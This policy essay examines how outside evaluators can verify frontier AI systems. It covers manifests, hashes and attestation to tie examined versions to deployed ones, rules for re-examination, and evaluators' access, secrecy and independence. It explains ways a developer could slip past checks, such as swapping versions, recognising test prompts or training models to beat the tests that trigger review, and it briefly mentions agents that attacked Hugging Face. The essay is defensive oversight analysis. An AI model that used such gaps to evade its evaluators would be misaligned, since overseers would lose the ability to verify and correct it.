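According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board's much harsher 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, although the board did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The board still could not confirm that Huawei's equipment ran the code examiners had read. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that Huawei could in principle have supplied clean code for review and installed a version with a backdoor. Identical hardware could also run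 different software versions in different parts of a network, so matching the reviewed code to one version would have left the others unchecked.

In 2020, the board reported that the number of vulnerabilities had risen significantly since 2018. One was of "national significance", though ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* notes that it was fixed before anyone could exploit it. According to Converge Digest, the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to correct the underlying problems.

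Proving that a product matches its source code, known as binary equivalence, does not improve the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) finally recorded progress on binary equivalence that met its expectations, but it found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020.

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that finding these problems showed that the centre was working properly. That is partly right, since outsiders without the source code would have struggled to find as much. But a code review is poor protection against a deliberate backdoor if the examiners cannot confirm that the product runs the code they reviewed. Gambling laboratories confirm this before they approve a machine, whereas Britain was trying to confirm it for equipment already in use.

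### What a hash of the weights leaves out

An evaluator can hash a model's weights during an examination and later check whether the developer has changed the file. But the weights are only part of the system people use. The developer can leave the weights unchanged and still rewrite the *system prompt* (the standing instructions given to the model), switch off a safety filter, or connect the model to a tool that runs the code it writes.

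A change in numerical precision is easier to overlook. To save memory, a server may round the weights as it loads them. If it rounds to the nearest eighth, a weight of 0.55 becomes 0.5. The stored file still has the approved hash, but the model calculates with different numbers. Most answers may barely change, but the evaluator cannot assume that every safety result will stay the same.

The check can also miss later training. A developer can keep the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file and combine them with the original weights whenever the model runs. The original file would still match, even if the changes had removed the model's refusals.

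The evaluator should therefore record a *manifest*, a list of everything that affects how the system behaves. It would include hashes of the weights, any fine-tuning files, the system prompt and the filters. It would also list the numerical precision, the other settings and the tools the model may use. A hash of the whole manifest gives the system a short identifier. If the identifier changes, the evaluator can compare the two manifests to see what changed. Some system prompts include the date or the user's name, so the evaluator should hash the template instead of the finished text.

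### Internal systems that keep changing

A manifest is most useful if the system stays the same long enough to be examined. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why systems that AI companies use only internally may change too often for this. Staff may be able to change the system prompt or connect the model to other systems, and some staff use versions trained to comply with any request. The company may also keep fine-tuning a system on its own code, or turn one system into several variants. No customer needs a stable version, so there may be no release date to prompt a new examination.

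Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes a little every day in February. By March, its abilities could be substantially different, even though the company considered each change too small to report. The EU code of practice names extra tools and more computing power per answer as reasons to update a model's safety report, but the developer judges whether a change is material. California and New York require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Between summaries, each developer uses its own criteria to determine which modifications it must disclose.

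Kwon and Casper analyzed laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026 and did not measure how quickly real internal systems change. Still, the danger they describe is the one that the bank rule against splitting changes is meant to prevent. AI companies could follow a similar rule by comparing each new version with the last one an evaluator examined, instead of with the previous day's version. If a model's score on a hacking test rises by two points a week, and a five-point rise requires a new examination, no single week's change would require one, but the total rise would reach six points in the third week.

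### When the evaluator should come back

The drug and bank rules suggest dividing changes to an AI system by how much harm they could do.

| Change since the last examination | What should happen | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, including a separate fine-tuning file | New examination before use, unless an agreed protocol covers it | Hashes of the weights and fine-tuning files |
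| A tool that gives the model new powers, such as starting training runs | New examination before use | The list of tools and permissions |
| A weaker or missing safety filter | New examination before use | The filter's hash and settings |
| Lower precision, or more computing power per answer | Advance notice and a repeat of the main tests | The server's settings |
| A reworded system prompt | A repeat of the main tests, with a new examination if the results change much | The prompt template's hash |
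| A stricter filter | Immediate use, with a record for the next visit | The filter's hash and the change log |

Kwon and Casper also list new abilities, sensitive uses and patterns of worrying incidents as possible triggers for a new assessment. These triggers could catch a dangerous change that looked minor in the manifest. But a company might train its models to do well on whichever tests would trigger an assessment.

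A company that fine-tunes an internal system every day could not wait for an evaluator each time. It could agree on a protocol like those the FDA approves. The evaluator would choose the tests and set the limits in advance for a specific kind of training. If a new version stayed within those limits, the company could use it at once and report it afterwards. Otherwise, the company would have to wait for the evaluator before using it.

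### Showing which version gave an answer

The easiest safeguard is to record the manifest's identifier in the log each time the system answers a request. A product name is not enough, because the developer can change the system without changing the name. Identifiers also help after an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on more than one model, so anyone investigating a similar attack would need to know which version produced each transcript.

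A developer's server that reports its own version has the same weakness as a slot machine that hashes its own program, because altered software could give a false report. Attestation provides better evidence, because a chip in the server signs a hash of the software that the server loaded. That software could be written to load only weights, filters and settings that match the manifest. Since prompts and tools can change while the server is running, the software would also have to add the current identifier to each log entry.

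Even then, the developer could run the examined system on some machines and a different one on the rest. Toms raises a similar problem in casinos, where a hash check covers only the machines that inspectors test, so the regulator also needs an accurate database of every machine on the floor. An AI evaluator could pick requests at random from the developer's network records and ask for the signed identifier of the system that answered each one. If 2% of requests went to an unexamined system, a sample of 200 would include none of those requests about 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018).

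Without attestation, the evaluator could open an ordinary customer account, repeat some prompts from the examination and compare the answers. This might expose a crude substitution, but it would probably miss a change that affected only rare requests. A dishonest developer could also recognise the prompts and send them to the examined version, though this would be harder if the evaluator had previously run them only inside an enclave.

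## Giving examiners rights, independence and duties of secrecy

An evaluator can read activations or compare hashes only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. Drug inspectors and bank examiners have a right of entry, and they can go to prison if they reveal the secrets they find. Evaluators have mostly worked at AI companies by invitation, under terms that the companies helped to write. Legislators who want to give evaluators a right of access also have to decide who pays them, who chooses them and what happens if they reveal secrets.

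### Prison for revealing a trade secret

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) bars employees across the US federal government from revealing a company's trade secrets, or information such as its profits and losses, without legal authority. An employee who does so can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed.

Drug law also makes it an offence for anyone who learns a secret process through an FDA inspection to reveal it or use it for their own advantage (21 U.S.C. 331(j)). An inspector who used a factory's secret process to start a business could therefore be guilty even if they told nobody about it.

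The owner of a secret cannot enforce these laws directly. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information unlawfully. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect.

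In banking, the duty of secrecy binds banks as well as examiners. Examination reports and ratings are *confidential supervisory information*, which belongs to the regulator, and a bank may not publish its own rating, even a good one. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that shows a regulator a legally privileged document, such as its lawyer's advice, can still withhold that document from people who sue the bank. AI developers would probably like the same protection, but the law does not cover a developer that shows a similar document to a private evaluator.

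Banking secrecy would be a poor precedent for the results of AI evaluations, because the public has a stronger claim to know that a product is dangerous than to know a bank's rating. A law could keep model weights and training methods secret while requiring evaluators to publish their main findings.

Private gambling laboratories are bound by their contracts with makers and by the conditions of their state registration. The Trade Secrets Act does not normally cover their staff, although anyone who steals a trade secret for someone else's benefit can face up to ten years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1832. A laboratory that lost its registration in Nevada could no longer certify machines there, so its managers have a strong reason to watch their employees, but the risk of losing registration matters less to an employee who is about to leave.

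An evaluator from a private body such as METR is in much the same position as a laboratory's employee. Congress could extend the Trade Secrets Act to licensed AI evaluators, which would take little effort and might reassure developers. But the risk of a year in prison is small compared with the value of a leading model, so the penalty could not replace a limit on egress.

### What recorded leaks can show

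Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the FDA, looked up the agency's coming decisions on new drugs and traded shares in the drugs' makers before the decisions were public. He made about $3.7 million and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2012.

In 2014, Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A former colleague still working there passed him confidential documents, which he used in his work for a bank he had once helped to supervise. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. In 2018, a jury convicted a former FDIC employee who had copied large banks' confidential plans for winding themselves up in a crisis.

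All of these people had legitimate access to at least some secrets, as Ron Harris did at Nevada's Gaming Control Board. Investigators could follow a share trade, a document on the wrong desk or a copied file. None of the three federal cases involved a drug maker's manufacturing process. A leak of that kind would be much harder to notice, because a rival that used it to improve how it purified a drug would look just like one that had worked out the improvement itself.

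The absence of known leaks is good evidence that inspections rarely cause them only if leaks are easy to detect. Suppose a regulator has made 20,000 inspections and knows of no leaked process. If it would have heard about every leak, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one inspection in about 6,700 causes one. If it would hear about only one leak in ten, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below about one in 670. Logs of evaluators' activity at AI companies would improve the evidence and help to clear an evaluator whom the developer wrongly suspects.

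### When an examiner wants to change jobs

An examiner who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, and one who moves to a rival takes the company's secrets along. In 2002, the OCC's examiner in charge of Riggs Bank left the agency and joined the bank. A Senate investigation later found serious failures in the bank's controls against money laundering and in the OCC's response to them.

Congress passed a cooling-off rule in 2004 (12 U.S.C. 1820(k)) for senior examiners who had broad, continuing responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last 12 months in the job. They may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. Anyone who does can be banned from the industry for up to five years, fined up to $250,000, or both. The rule doesn't cover junior examiners or stop a senior examiner from going straight to a rival bank.

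There is less evidence that job prospects make examiners lenient than such stories suggest. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state examiners who take turns examining the same US banks. The federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources.

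A ban on AI evaluators joining competitors of the developer they examined would do more to protect training methods than the bank rule, which covers jobs at the examined company, because that company already knows its own secrets. A one-year ban may be long enough to protect many methods. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, developers will need only about 35% as much after a year, and many older methods will be worth less. A few important ideas could stay valuable for longer.

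Evaluators with rare skills may refuse a job that bars them from the industry for a year, unless someone pays them during that year. People already move freely between AI policy and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for a California state agency, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise and do not show that anyone was biased, but an evaluator should have to disclose them.

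### Who pays and who chooses

Industry fees supply almost half of the FDA's budget and nearly all of the OCC's, but the companies that pay them cannot choose their inspectors. In Nevada, the maker of a gambling machine pays the laboratory that tests it and chooses that laboratory from the state's list.

Even compulsory fees can give a company influence if the regulator depends on a few large payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw US savings institutions, received 12% to 15% of its revenue from one of them, Washington Mutual. The agency's examiners identified problems there for years, but the agency did little about them before the bank collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. Congress later abolished the agency.

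AI evaluators could easily become more dependent than that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading AI developers. An evaluator that worked for all five and charged them equally would get 20% of its income from each.

The terms attached to fees can also affect an examination. The FDA's fees for reviewing new drugs come with deadlines that the agency negotiates with the industry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. Even so, lawmakers who make AI developers pay for evaluations should be cautious about guaranteeing them a decision by launch day.

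Some of the best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required each factory to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and left about half of them under this system. They randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

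Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' choice of auditor. For example, the fixed fee was higher than many factories had been paying, so auditors could afford to do the work properly. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors can report far more honestly when their customers no longer control their income.

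AI companies may soon adopt a system close to the one that failed in Gujarat. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the contract.

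Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators from a list of qualified candidates. A second evaluator could repeat 10% of the tests, chosen at random. An evaluator who falsified 20 results would have about a 12% chance of going undetected (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Repeating tests would not catch an evaluator who ran weak tests honestly, so the public body would also have to review the choice of tests.

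### Public officials or private evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a pattern in how high-risk industries divide auditing between public and private bodies. It compares nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. It rates each industry on the harm it could do to outsiders, the uncertainty about its risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information and how far a few companies dominate the market.

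Public bodies did more of the auditing where these ratings were high. In aviation, they help design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state only checks the auditors.

Applying this pattern to AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box evaluations of critical risks. These tests can reveal ways to misuse a model and have no standard method. Private firms could run most black-box tests and audit a developer's management and security, all under public oversight. A white-box team might combine officials, government-appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

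The study shows who audits these industries but does not measure whether public auditors catch more faults. It covers only nine cases and uses rough measures, such as the length of international standards to gauge uncertainty, so it cannot rule out that history or politics explains the pattern. The recommendation is most convincing for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking, which a government may be unable to share with a private firm.

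Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. At $300,000 each, 200 employees would cost $60 million a year before computing, or $12 million for each of five developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate advanced AI, defines a "very large" developer partly as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. For such a company, $12 million is less than 0.4% of average annual spending on AI development. Hiring 200 qualified people at government salaries would be harder than raising the money.

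Supporters of private evaluators think governments would be too slow. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet and that somebody will have to keep rebuilding them as models improve. It credits small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce with the strongest independent work. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

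Stein and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of settled tests. They would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. An auditor who is still inventing a test can make it easy without breaking a rule, whereas anyone can see whether an auditor skipped a step in a settled test.

The two positions conflict less if the people who design a test don't have to be the people a developer hires to run it. Private groups could compete to design better tests, using models with public weights for example, while a public body decided who ran those tests on a secret model. Competition for developers' business, by contrast, improves tests only if developers want strict ones.

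The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers. But it warns that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The FDA's unfilled inspector posts show that a regulator can easily have the legal power to inspect without enough staff to use it.

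### What AI law opens to evaluators

Few laws give anyone a clear right to study a model's internals.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who examines | Does it reach model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Probably, though it does not name weights or activations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Evaluators whom the developer engages | Only if "appropriate" access includes them |
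| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody gains a right to test the model | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar framework to California's | Depends on duties beyond those it shares with California | Not through the disclosure duties it shares with California |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Federal agencies | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill | Private organisations that the government licenses | Arguably, through access to "systems" |
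| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Not by requiring approval alone |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Possibly, depending on their permissions |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | The Department of Energy | Yes, including the weights |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act grants the strongest power already in force. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when it cannot tell from documents whether the developer has complied, or when it needs to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It may request access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover probes and gradients, but a developer could dispute this. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,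 whichever is higher.

Article 78 of the Act also requires officials to request only what is strictly necessary, protect what they receive and delete it when they no longer need it. The Act leaves the practical details of evaluations, including how the Commission selects outside experts, to implementing rules. For white-box work, those rules need to establish whose computers the experts use, which operations they may run and who checks the results they take away.

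The EU code of practice calls for developers to bring in outside evaluators, but a developer may go without them if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception allows less scrutiny when evaluators are scarce, which is another argument for public funding.

California's SB 53 relies on what developers write about themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says they must publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, protection of unreleased weights and plans for incidents, and issue a report before releasing a model. Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify" and reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but says California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation. Without access to the model, the state can check whether a developer's documents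 are consistent, but it may not learn that a safety test was badly designed.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that developers who take part may be asked to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

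The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Using their assessors would separate the two jobs without sending secret tests to a company that developers pay. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had not published the framework, so even the range of models it covers is unclear. Thirty days would be enough for serious white-box work, but only if the agencies receive more access than a login provides.

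The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and "systems". The organisation would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not soften it before officials saw it. The organisation would also have to describe any important limit on its access.

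A second kind of auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could require this auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. It could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on a favourable result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. These rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

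Under the July text, a licensed organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a reason to be strict, although the threat may seem remote compared with losing a client next year. The developer would also have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours as a critical safety incident, so a leak through an evaluator could not stay private.

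By December 2026, the three main proposals before Congress were a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which are compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent verification organisations, and MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The power to refuse approval would give officials a strong bargaining position, but they would still have to know what access to demand.

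The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Stein and colleagues recommend. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use, including models that may never reach a customer. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider delay its biggest problem, since most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

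None of these three bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but judged that this provision made it harmful on balance. A federal law that overrode stronger state laws could stop a state from giving evaluators a right to white-box tests.

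Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, lists weights among what a developer must hand over. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that officials could also demand details of the model's architecture. With the weights and those details, the government could run the model itself, so this right of access is both the most powerful and the most dangerous to grant.

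A safer law would list the operations that evaluators may run on the developer's equipment, as an access contract should, and state that it gives them no right to remove the weights. Developers would then find it harder to dispute what "systems" means, and evaluators would not have to choose between using an online interface and demanding full access.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

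The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the communications and the policies. On either account, other employees now have reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's question, because they may not know whether a useful answer would be a breach. Even an evaluator with a contractual right to interview staff could get only cautious replies.

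US banks may not dismiss employees for giving federal regulators information about possible violations of the law (12 U.S.C. 1831j). California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at AI companies who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The recipients it lists do not include private evaluators such as METR, even those the company has invited in.

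Legislators could add licensed evaluators to that list. Until they do, an access contract could list the subjects that staff may discuss and provide a secure channel for discussing them. The developer could also promise not to punish anyone who answers in good faith within those limits. An employee who is unsure could ask a named official at the company for a same-day ruling, and the evaluator could record every refusal in the final report.
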